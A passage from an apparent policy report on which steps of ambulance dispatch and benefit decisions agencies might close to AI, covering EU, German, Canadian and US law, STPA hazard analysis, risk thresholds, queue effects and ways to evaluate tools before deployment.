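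An agency that wants to keep AI out of refusals should count summaries as influence on the decision, whatever the final guidelines say. There are reasonable arguments against treating every summary tool as high-risk. Officials already miss things in long files, and a summary that links each statement to its page might help them miss fewer. A high-risk label could also discourage agencies from using the safer tools. These arguments support lighter duties, but they do not show that a summary has no influence on the decision.

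The draft closes one loophole by treating tools that work together as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A component that would be exempt alone then loses its exemption, so a summarizing tool is high-risk if it feeds software that recommends refusals. The same rule applies to AI agents that pass tasks to one another.

#### Legal questions and incomplete forms

A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, while a tool that only points officials to the relevant provisions and internal guidance could be exempt as preparatory work. The policy-search tools that some US states give their eligibility workers could do both, depending on what the worker asks, but a classification based on the maker's intended purpose can't change from one question to the next.

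In an example from border control, the European Commission suggests that software which detects incomplete forms, so that the office can return them to applicants, could be exempt as a narrow procedural task. But in a benefit office with a deadline, someone whose form is wrongly returned as incomplete can lose her payments, especially if the office closes late cases automatically.

### Decisions based solely on automation

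The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and already limits systems that the AI Act will not reach until 2027 or later. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. Referring a caller to an advice line instead of sending an ambulance would very probably count as a similarly significant effect.

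The right has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public agencies, because it lets a parliament hand the decision to software. Even then, an automated decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Nearly every medical call and disability claim involves such data.

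Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection regulators explained in 2018 guidelines that adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Even so, an agency can usually comply by giving real power to a person who then follows the software most of the time.

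In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, by claiming that a human made the final decision. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank would claim that a human had decided, the agency would claim that it had only supplied a number, and neither would owe the applicant the protection of Article 22.

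The SCHUFA ruling concerned private contracts, but its reasoning extends naturally to a fraud score that nearly always determines whether a claim goes to an investigator. It could also cover a suggested ambulance priority that dispatchers almost never change. In either case, having a person nominally make the decision would not be enough. But the Court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and it found the evidence unusually clear in SCHUFA's case because a poor score led to refusal almost every time. To judge whether the ruling might apply, an agency would need to count how often its staff depart from the software's output.

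Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are lawful, while keeping the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The United Kingdom has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits significant automated decisions if people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data, such as health data. If an agency relies only on data protection law to reserve a decision to people, a change in that law could allow the decision to be automated.

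### Rules that name a human decider

Under section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, a person must decide whenever the law leaves an authority discretion over what to do, such as whether to waive a fee, or a margin of judgement in applying a vague standard. The authority may fully automate other decisions only if another legal provision allows it.

Social benefits have a separate, looser rule. Under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a decision unless something about the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automated process would otherwise miss. The section does not mention discretion, though a case that calls for it would usually give an official a reason to step in.

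Oddly, claimants who depend on the money get the weaker wording, partly because benefit offices issue huge numbers of decisions that follow from a birth date or a fixed rate. The duty to consider what the claimant has added is also a practical safeguard that other agencies could copy. If a claimant writes something in the free-text box that the system cannot process, the case should go to a person by default.

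Both German rules concern decisions that software makes alone. An official with discretion may still read the software's recommendation before deciding, so neither rule stops software from influencing the decision.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, sorts decisions into four levels by their impact. Level I covers minor, brief and reversible effects, while level IV covers very serious ones that may be permanent. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, and these need an impact assessment too.

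Reversibility is a sensible criterion for both dispatch and benefits, since back payments can repair some of the harm from a delayed benefit, while the harm from a late ambulance often cannot be undone. The weakness is that the department that wants the system also completes the questionnaire that sets its level. If the department scores a benefit system at level II, software is allowed to refuse claims. Publishing the assessment offers some protection because it gives outsiders a chance to object. The directive binds only federal departments, so it covers federal benefits such as employment insurance but not provincial welfare or ambulance dispatch.

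In the United States, the law reserves decisions to people most clearly in SNAP, the federal food aid programme that states administer. The Food and Nutrition Act requires the state staff who certify households to be employed under a merit system, which means they are hired and promoted on ability rather than political favour. The regulation, 7 CFR 272.4, requires those employees to conduct the eligibility interviews and bars volunteers and other outsiders from interviewing or certifying applicants.

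The rule was about who the state may employ. A state could not plausibly claim that a chatbot is a merit-system employee, so handing the interview or the certification to one would break the rule. But the rule does not stop an employee from certifying whatever a system recommends. It also protects the granting of food aid better than its continuation. Each household is certified for a fixed period, and if nobody recertifies it in time, its benefits end without anyone deciding that the family no longer qualifies.

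### Rules that apply only to adverse outcomes

An older US law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, protects people only against unfavorable decisions. Agencies often compare records by computer, for instance to find benefit recipients with undeclared wages. An agency may not suspend, cut or refuse a federal benefit because of such a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and given her time to contest the finding. An agency board can waive the verification for certain kinds of data if it is highly confident in them.

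The Act does not require a human to do the verifying. It covers matches between sets of records, not predictions about people, so a fraud score built from one agency's own files might fall outside it. Still, long before modern AI, Congress accepted the central idea that refusing a payment can require stronger proof than making one, because a wrong refusal and a wrong payment harm different people.

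Two state health insurance laws limit what AI may decide. In California, since January 2025, an insurer's AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a physician or another competent licensed professional may determine. Texas Senate Bill 815, which the legislature passed in 2025, bars the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". They may still use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

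The Texas wording comes closest to an exclusion as defined here, because "partly" covers software that contributes to a refusal without issuing it. California's word "delay" is just as useful for dispatch, where a downgrade often means a longer wait rather than a refusal. Neither law governs welfare offices or call centres, but an agency could borrow from both. It should be more careful about copying the exception for fraud detection, which may be a side function in an insurance company, because adverse decisions in a benefit agency often begin with a fraud flag.

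### American duties that leave the decision open

The main document for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The office presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions in emergency services and decisions about access to federal benefits.

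An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. As Hoffmann observed of federal impact assessments, these requirements don't settle whether AI should take part in the decision at all. States run Medicaid and SNAP, and local centres answer most 911 calls, so the memo mainly matters here for benefits that federal agencies pay directly, such as Social Security.

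States have begun to regulate their own agencies. Texas Senate Bill 1964, from 2025, places extra duties, such as assessments, on the use of AI that is a controlling factor in decisions about access to government services. Montana's House Bill 178, from the same year, goes further by requiring a person in a responsible position to review an AI recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. Because the Montana act covers local as well as state government, it could apply to both a county's 911 centre and a benefit office. It is not specific to either, and it would let software propose a refusal for a human to approve.

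### Who must decide what

The last column below separates rules that keep AI from influencing a decision from those that only keep it from having the last word.

| Decision | Rule | Who must decide | May AI influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful treatment based on a social score (EU) | AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody may use the AI score | No |
| Benefit eligibility (EU) | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, point 5(a) | A human, unless a GDPR exception applies | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
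| Emergency call priority (EU) | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, point 5(d) | A human, unless a GDPR exception applies | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Administrative decisions with discretion (Germany) | Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | An official | Yes |
| Social benefits (Germany) | Social Code, Book X, section 31a | Software, unless the case gives a reason for an official to handle it | Yes |
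| Federal decisions at impact levels III and IV (Canada) | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human | Yes, after an impact assessment |
| Certifying households for food aid (US) | Food and Nutrition Act; 7 CFR 272.4 | Merit-system staff | Not addressed |
| Cutting or refusing a federal benefit after a computer match (US) | Computer Matching Act | The agency, normally after independent verification | Yes |
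| Refusing treatment as medically unnecessary (health insurers in California) | State insurance law | A licensed professional | Not as the basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Refusing treatment requests (insurance reviewers in Texas) | Senate Bill 815 | A human reviewer | No, apart from administrative support and fraud detection |
| High-impact federal decisions (US) | Memorandum M-25-21 | Not reserved to a human | Yes, with testing, oversight and appeals |
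| State and local decisions affecting rights (Montana) | House Bill 178 | A responsible person must review the AI's output | Yes |

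## Choosing which steps to close to AI

The law allows AI some influence over most steps in dispatch and benefit decisions, so an agency that wants firmer limits has to set them itself. Hoffmann, in an article for the Petrie-Flom Center, proposes that agencies examine the interests at stake, the nature of the decision, the technology, the role of the people involved and the legal constraints. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) offers 132 questions for a similar purpose, developed with 32 agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Both frameworks are for judging a whole project, so an agency deciding whether to exclude AI from a single step needs narrower questions.

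### Listing the steps and outputs

The agency first lists every step where a person or software affects what happens to a call or claim. Some of these steps look like inaction, such as leaving a call where it is in the queue or not reopening a closed case. Beside each step, the agency writes every AI output that reaches it. The list should be as broad as Canada's directive, which covers systems that support a decision at any point in the process, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

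For a referral to a nurse line, the list of AI outputs might include a transcript, a translation, a suggested problem type and a forecast of how many ambulances will be free in the next hour. The forecast is not a referral tool, but a call-taker who sees that ambulances are about to run short may refer more people. The list should also cover alerts that could have appeared but did not, because staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

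### Five questions about each step

1. Which direction of error does the harm?
2. Can the agency undo the harm, and how fast?
3. Would the person affected know about the decision, and could she object in time?
4. Does the decision turn on facts outside the record, or on discretion?
5. Would an error ever show in the data?

An agency can bar AI from just one outcome of a decision if mistakes in that direction do much more harm. For example, it might let software approve benefit claims but not refuse them, because a wrong refusal can make a family lose its home, while a wrong approval mostly loses the agency money. This doesn't work for steps that allocate something scarce, such as ambulances, because giving more to one caller leaves less for another.

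The agency's ability to undo the harm depends on how soon it corrects the error, as well as on money. In cardiac arrest, each minute without defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by 10%, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022). A dispatcher who corrects a wrong priority after five minutes may therefore be too late to save the patient. A benefit office can pay arrears, but it cannot reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

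People can only object to decisions they know about. A claimant who is refused benefits normally gets a letter, but a caller who drops from third to seventh in the queue isn't told, and a claimant whose payment is delayed by a fraud flag may think the bank is responsible.

A child crying in the background of a call, or a claimant's reason for missing an appointment, can decide a case without appearing in any field the software reads. Better data might solve part of this problem, but it would not remove the need for discretion in cases where two officials with the same facts could reasonably disagree and somebody has to answer for the choice.

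The last question is the easiest to forget. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, judged an AI tool mainly by the vital signs ambulance crews took when they reached the patient. This works for patients who get an ambulance, but if the service refers a caller elsewhere, no crew examines her. If she dies at home that night, perhaps nobody will connect her death with the call.

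Appeals are a similarly incomplete record. In a lawsuit over US insurer UnitedHealth's use of AI, the plaintiffs allege a 90% error rate because nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, so the rate among the rest could be much lower, and nobody outside the company can tell. Hoffmann reports that a court ordered the company in March 2026 to disclose the AI's error rates.

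An agency should not combine the five answers into a score, because a good answer to one question rarely makes up for a bad answer to another. If an error could do lasting harm and would probably stay hidden, the agency should close the step to AI. If the person affected would notice an error and the agency could quickly reverse it, ordinary testing and appeals may be enough. When the decision depends on discretion, software can collect documents but should not recommend an outcome.

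### A method for finding hazards

The five questions help only with errors that somebody has thought of, and there are few past examples to draw on. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, found mostly retrospective studies, with little testing of systems outside the places where researchers built them. An agency therefore needs a systematic way to imagine what could go wrong.

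Failure mode and effects analysis, an older method, examines how each component could fail and what would follow. It tends to miss accidents in which every component works as designed. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find these as well.

Sujan and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which an AI system recognised cardiac arrest better than emergency call-takers did, but call-takers who had its help did not improve significantly. A test of the software alone could not have revealed how little it helped them.

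Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. It must be something the agency can control. An ambulance service cannot prevent every heart attack, but it can control whether someone having one waits without an ambulance.
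2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it in the wrong situation, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work backwards to loss scenarios, which explain why somebody would take the unsafe action, or why a safe action would not be carried out.

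The table applies the third step to one dispatch decision and one benefit decision. The hazards are a patient in danger without an ambulance, a service with no ambulance left for the next emergency, an entitled household without money, and public money going to someone not entitled to it.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Referring a caller to a nurse | Suspending a benefit payment |
|---|---|---|
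| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The call-taker sends the last free ambulance to a minor complaint | The agency keeps paying after confirming that the claimant has died |
| Somebody takes it in the wrong situation | The call-taker refers someone who is having a heart attack | The agency suspends a claimant who still qualifies |
| The timing or order is wrong | The call-taker refers the caller before asking about breathing | The agency suspends the payment before the claimant has had time to reply |
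| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because a referral is a single act | The agency keeps the suspension in place after the claimant has sent proof |

The analyst turns each entry into a constraint by reversing it. For example, the call-taker must not refer anyone before asking about breathing. AI does not appear in any of these constraints because the analysis starts from the decision rather than the product. The analyst considers AI in the fourth step, often as the source of a false belief.

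Suppose a caller says in Spanish that she is tired and her jaw aches, which can be signs of a heart attack. The translation software writes "toothache", and the call-taker refers her to a nurse. A suitable rule is that a call-taker who is relying on machine translation may not refer the caller until a human interpreter has joined the call.

A claimant might send the benefit office a photo of her payslip that the document reader cannot read, so it registers nothing. The official sees no reply and suspends her payment. The STPA handbook warns about controllers that assume a default value when information is missing, and here the official assumes that a claimant who hasn't replied no longer qualifies. The agency could require a person to look at everything the claimant has sent before anyone suspends her payment. An auditor can check compliance against the agency's records. *Hazard Management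 in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA in a hospital setting, likewise recommends testable requirements.

Loss scenarios also include safe actions that never take effect. For example, a nurse might send a caller back for an ambulance, but software that screens out duplicate calls might discard the second request.

Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. An agency cannot cross "refers someone who is having a heart attack" off the list because a supervisor reviews referrals. The analysis takes substantial work but is feasible. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. According to the paper, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

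The handbook describes its four categories of unsafe action as provably complete, but analysts can still overlook cases within a category. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find such gaps. A more basic limitation is that STPA does not estimate how often anything happens. Almost every output will appear in some scenario, and the table lists harm from referring too few callers as well as too many, so an agency still has to weigh those harms against each other.

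### When a downgrade is worth the risk

Let p be the chance that a caller has a true emergency, L the loss if the service misses it, and B the benefit to someone else of the ambulance that a downgrade frees. The expected loss from a downgrade is p × L, so the downgrade is worth making only if p × L < B, or p < B/L.

If missing an emergency is 2,000 times as bad as freeing an ambulance is good, the ratio is 1 to 2,000 and the threshold is 0.05%. The service may downgrade a caller only if fewer than one in 2,000 callers like her has a true emergency. The threshold changes in proportion to the ratio:

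| Ratio of B to L | Threshold for p | Missed emergencies per 10,000 downgrades at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 5% | 500 |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 to 500 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Medical statisticians use nearly the same rule to decide when a test result should lead to treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. Their threshold is B/(B + L), since an unnecessary biopsy does harm only if there is no cancer. B/L fits dispatch better because a downgrade frees the ambulance whether or not the caller is in danger, at least until someone discovers the mistake. The two formulas give almost identical thresholds when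 the ratio of B to L is 1 to 2,000, but at 1 to 4, B/(B + L) gives 20% and B/L gives 25%.

The threshold applies to p, the share of callers referred to nurses who have emergencies, while the undertriage rate is the share of emergencies that are referred to nurses. Suppose a service takes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are emergencies, and refers 4,000 callers to nurses. If five of those 4,000 are emergencies, the undertriage rate is 5%, but p is 0.125%, two and a half times the threshold for a ratio of 1 to 2,000. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 5% undertriage rate for a tool that exceeds the threshold.

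An agency that cannot show that p is below the threshold should keep the downgrade closed to AI. It has to show this for each kind of caller the tool would downgrade, because an average below the threshold can hide a group whose p is above it, such as older people with vague symptoms. If the threshold is very low, the agency also needs many cases to confirm that p is below it.

The rule applies to nurses and call-takers as well as to software. If staff already refer true emergencies more often than the threshold allows, they may be less accurate than the AI being kept out. That would be a good reason to test the AI and to refer fewer callers in the meantime, but not to let the AI refer callers before anyone knows its error rate.

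### Who should set the ratio

Doctors can estimate how many patients die after a delay of a given length, and dispatch services can use their records to measure how soon a freed ambulance reaches someone else. But how much risk to one caller is acceptable for the sake of the next is a value judgement that these figures can't settle, and the two callers would probably disagree about it.

A 2003 conference of emergency medicine specialists could not agree on how much undertriage is acceptable when crews refer patients to other kinds of care, according to *Suboptimal prehospital decision-making for referral to alternative levels of care*. Without an agreed standard, researchers choose their own limits. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits of 5% for urgent undertriage and 30% for overtriage because no authority had set any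 for this kind of remote advice. This is reasonable in a study, and the researchers set the limits before the analysis. But it is a poor way to run a public service, where the people who choose the limits should be accountable to those who bear the risk.

The body that answers publicly for the service, such as a health authority's board or an elected council, should therefore set the ratio. Clinicians and dispatchers should advise on the facts, and the vendor should have no vote. Hoffmann recommends asking for public input through formal comments, town halls and groups that represent the people affected. Kawakami and colleagues suggest publishing a report that includes the main counter-arguments. The body should also publish the results for several ratios, so that people can see how much the choice of ratio affects them.

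Every service that refers callers elsewhere instead of sending an ambulance already accepts some ratio of missed emergencies to unnecessary dispatches, even if nobody has written it down. Some people will object to accepting any missed emergencies, but a service that took no risk could never refer a caller, and its ambulances would sometimes be attending minor complaints when somebody's heart stopped.

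The benefit B also varies by the hour. Freeing an ambulance may save the next caller's life on a busy night, but it achieves almost nothing when several ambulances are idle. If the threshold rose automatically with demand, a service could justify riskier downgrades by running fewer ambulances. The board should therefore fix the ratio in advance for defined conditions, and explain publicly why if the service keeps declaring the busiest condition.

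### Why raising a priority is not harmless

A natural compromise is to let AI raise a caller's priority but never lower it. In a queue, however, raising one caller lowers others. Suppose four patients are waiting, an ambulance becomes free every 20 minutes, and the AI moves the last patient to the front:

| Patient | Wait before (minutes) | Wait after (minutes) | Change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
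| A | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| D | 80 | 20 | −60 |

Patient D saves 60 minutes and the other three lose 20 minutes each, so the total wait is unchanged. Moving D to the front helps overall only if a minute matters more to D than it does, on average, to A, B and C. The AI has in effect downgraded three people without changing their priority. It could also put A at the back of the queue by raising the priority of B, C and D.

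Most of the people who lose are those who already wait longest. In Victoria, Australia, the median time from call to dispatch was 2 minutes for the most urgent cases and 29.5 minutes for Code 3, a much less urgent category, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Ambulance Ramping* (2026).

This risk has been studied more in radiology, where the FDA named it when creating its class of triage software and FDA researchers have since modelled it. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates a moderately busy clinic with one radiologist and software that flags one type of stroke. As the software flagged more scans, patients with that stroke saved more time, until about 20% of the scans without it were also flagged. At that point, the wait for patients with a different kind of brain injury had grown by less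 than about 15 minutes. With more false alarms, the savings shrank and the other group's delay grew to about 50 minutes.

Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, simulated an outpatient department in India with 368 invented patients. Their AI raised the urgency of about 111 of them, and the "high" group grew from 36 to about 178. The average wait in that group was 52.2 minutes, compared with 1.1 minutes under fixed triage rules. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes instead of 0.9. Gupta and colleagues argue that the AI identified urgent patients correctly, but the simulation made patients deteriorate at random, at rates the researchers chose, so it cannot show how many real patients would need to move up. It does show how a "high" label stops getting patients seen quickly when nearly half the queue has it.

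Banning all priority increases would also be a mistake, because patients get worse while they wait. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models a queue in which less urgent patients can become urgent. In that model, giving urgent patients stronger priority can shorten waits for both groups, because people who deteriorate move up. If nobody's condition changes, shortening one group's wait lengthens the other's. An agency could let a dispatcher raise the priority of anyone who has new symptoms and limit only the increases that AI prompts.

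One such limit is a cap on how often AI may move other calls ahead of the same call. If the cap is one and an ambulance becomes free every 20 minutes, the AI can add no more than 20 minutes to anyone's wait. This is better than capping how many calls the AI moves up per shift, which is simple but does not protect any particular caller, who could be overtaken every time. The drawback is that the AI may reach the cap just before it detects a real emergency, so dispatchers must remain free to move that call up themselves.

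Another limit is to let AI rank calls only within one priority band. Spangler and colleagues did this in two Swedish regions. A nurse first decided that each patient needed an ambulance but not an emergency response, and the AI then indicated which waiting patient was at highest risk. The researchers chose this band because its patients were at relatively low risk and would not face the dangers of being referred elsewhere instead of getting an ambulance. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the AI and 62.5% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

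A band keeps AI from pushing back an emergency that the nurse has recognised, but not one that she has missed. If she puts a patient with a heart attack in the lower band, the AI might shorten his wait by ranking him first or lengthen it by ranking him last. The band works best alongside a cap on overtaking.

### Fraud flags that delay payment

A fraud flag can work the same way when the agency holds a payment until an investigator reviews the case. Suppose an office can clear four flagged cases a day and 40 are waiting. The last claimant waits ten working days, and another 20 false flags ahead of her would add five more. Each false flag therefore harms the person wrongly flagged and delays payment to everyone behind them in the queue.

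The threshold needs a small change, because an agency gains nothing by withholding a payment that was due. Let q be the chance that a flagged claimant is entitled to the money, L the harm of withholding it from someone who is, and B the benefit of withholding it from someone who is not. Withholding the payment makes sense only if q × L is less than (1 − q) × B, which means q must be below B/(B + L). If wrongly withholding a payment is four times as bad as wrongly making one, the threshold is 20%, so more than four flags in five must be right.

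Michigan's unemployment agency fell far short of that. Kawakami and colleagues report that its fraud detection system, MiDAS, was wrong in over 90% of the cases it flagged, and that the agency discovered this only after more than two years. An agency could justify holding payments based on flags this unreliable only if it believed that a wrong payment is at least nine times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, a ratio few officials would defend in public. A participant in the same study described trying to dissuade agency leaders from using a model to choose fraud investigations, because it would have produced many false positives and investigations are highly intrusive.

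Both limits on raising calls have an equivalent here. The agency can cap the number of payments on hold at what its investigators can clear before the next payment date, and pay everyone else as usual. It can also let AI rank only the cases that officials have already chosen for review on other grounds. Continuing every payment during the review is a stronger safeguard than either limit. It removes most of the harm from waiting, though a flagged claimant still faces an investigation that others avoid.

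## What can stand in for clinical trials

Before an agency lets AI downgrade calls, it has to know how many of those callers would be in danger. The best evidence would come from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which calls the AI handles and researchers compare what happens to the two groups of patients. Such trials are rare even in medicine. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers studied 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three. For dispatch, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* lists two randomised trials, neither of which tested an AI that refers callers away from an ambulance.

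Agencies can gather evidence more cheaply than by running clinical trials. Each method has its own weaknesses, and nearly all are limited because agencies seldom find out what happened to the people they turned away.

### Replay on past cases

In a replay, an agency runs the AI on past cases with known outcomes and compares the AI's answers with what staff decided. This is fairly quick and puts nobody at risk.

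Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, trained a model on 80% of 361,506 ambulance cases from Singapore and tested it on the rest. The model reduced overtriage from 45.7% to 31.1% of cases, but undertriage rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. The researchers had tuned the model to match the call-takers' undertriage rate, but it did so only on the training cases. Although the paper describes the two undertriage rates as similar, Singapore's service responds to more than 190,000 calls a year, so an increase of 1.4 percentage points would mean about 2,700 more undertriaged cases annually.

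Wang and colleagues used the priority that paramedics assigned at the scene as the correct answer. Choosing a different standard can change the result. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) tested a risk score on ambulance calls in Uppsala, Sweden. Given one patient who died within two days and one who did not, the score ranked the one who died higher 79% of the time, compared with 66% for the nurses' priorities. But if the score alone had set the priorities, 75% of the patients in the lowest-priority group would have needed some intervention from the ambulance crew, compared with about 61% under the nurses' priorities. Someone with a severe allergic reaction, for example, needs a crew quickly but may need little from the hospital afterwards.

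Replays also lose cases. Spangler and colleagues excluded 44% of their 68,668 records, for reasons such as invalid identity numbers and patients the crew treated and left at home. The results barely changed when they included the patients left at home. Even so, ambulance records cannot include callers who never got an ambulance.

A good result in one place may not hold in another. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that a sepsis warning tool used by hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis when researchers tested it at a large academic centre. In the review of dispatch research, none of the 11 model-building studies included such a test, so an agency should replay its own past calls through the AI. The records contain only answers to the questions call-takers asked, so a replay cannot show how an AI that asks its own questions would perform.

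### Silent runs

In a silent run, the AI works on live cases while its output stays hidden from everyone deciding them. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology laboratories, adds that nobody may change the system during the trial. The paper cites a review that counted 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) recommends silent runs because hospitals rarely know how an AI product performs on their own patients.

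Live cases are often harder than past ones. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, researchers ran an AI silently for three months on 884 clinical notes. It did worse than it had on older notes, which the researchers attribute to changes in how clinicians wrote and in the mix of patients. It agreed with human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62% of the notes.

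A silent run in a call centre would also record practical failures, such as delayed advice, before anyone relied on the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool in Kenyan clinics that often gave its advice too late because the clinics' systems were slow, a problem nobody had noticed in testing before deployment.

Silent runs have another advantage in dispatch. When the AI would refer a caller to a nurse but the call-taker sends an ambulance, the crew finds out whether the AI was wrong. The agency should count the emergencies crews find, not deaths, because the ambulance may have saved the patient. If the call-taker also chooses the nurse, no crew goes and the outcome stays unknown.

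Staff do not see a tool's output during a silent run, so it cannot change their behaviour. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore cautions that a silent run cannot directly establish whether a tool saves staff time. It also cannot show whether staff would follow bad advice, which needs a separate test. The Kenyan clinics partly got around this limit by running the tool silently for clinicians who did not have access to it. They then compared these clinicians with those who had access, looking at what each group did in situations where an alert appeared or would have appeared.

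### Simulated callers and test claims

An agency can also invent cases for which it knows the right answer. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), Derkx, Rethans and colleagues trained people to pose as patients or parents and make 357 calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours medical centres, none of which noticed. Call handlers underestimated the urgency in 41% of the calls and overestimated it in 1%.

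Six of the seven scripts came in pairs that differed in a single answer, which the caller gave only if asked:

| Problem | Detail that made it urgent | Correct advice without the detail | Correct advice with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |
| Child who is vomiting | A head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |

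For nosebleeds and vomiting, the staff recommended care at home almost regardless of the script, which happened to be right for half the scripts. Without the pairs, they would have seemed competent at handling these complaints. On average, they asked only 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered obligatory.

Paired cases work even better for testing software, because an agency can run thousands of them without occupying a phone line. A benefit office could submit two claims that are identical except for one payslip and check that only the relevant part of the result changes. It should use a test copy of the system so that the made-up claims don't trigger real payments.

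Simulated cases cannot show how often errors happen in ordinary work, because they are chosen to be difficult. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) cites a review noting that studies with simulated patients found inadequate advice, while studies of real patients found that most received appropriate advice. Both findings can be true if dangerous calls are rare. The Dutch scripts also included no case that needed immediate care, so the study provides little evidence about cardiac arrest.

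AI can now also play the caller. For *DispatchMAS*, four physicians judged 100 calls in which one AI agent played the caller and another the dispatcher. This makes practice calls easy to produce, but an artificial caller may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would, so an AI that handles artificial callers well may still fail with real ones.

### Asking experts to decide again

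Experts can review a random sample of real files and make their own decision on each one. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 24 physicians did this with 1,294 recorded calls in Denmark. The study compared calls answered by general practitioners, nurses and other physicians, and found rates of clinically relevant undertriage from 3.7% to 7.3%.

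Small samples can reveal common faults. Belgium tested its out-of-hours number, 1733, before relying on it, and found that operators had filed 30% of calls under "unclear problem" although only 11.9% were unclear. Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues then changed the protocol and audited a random 180 of the 756 calls in the revised category (*The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, 2021).

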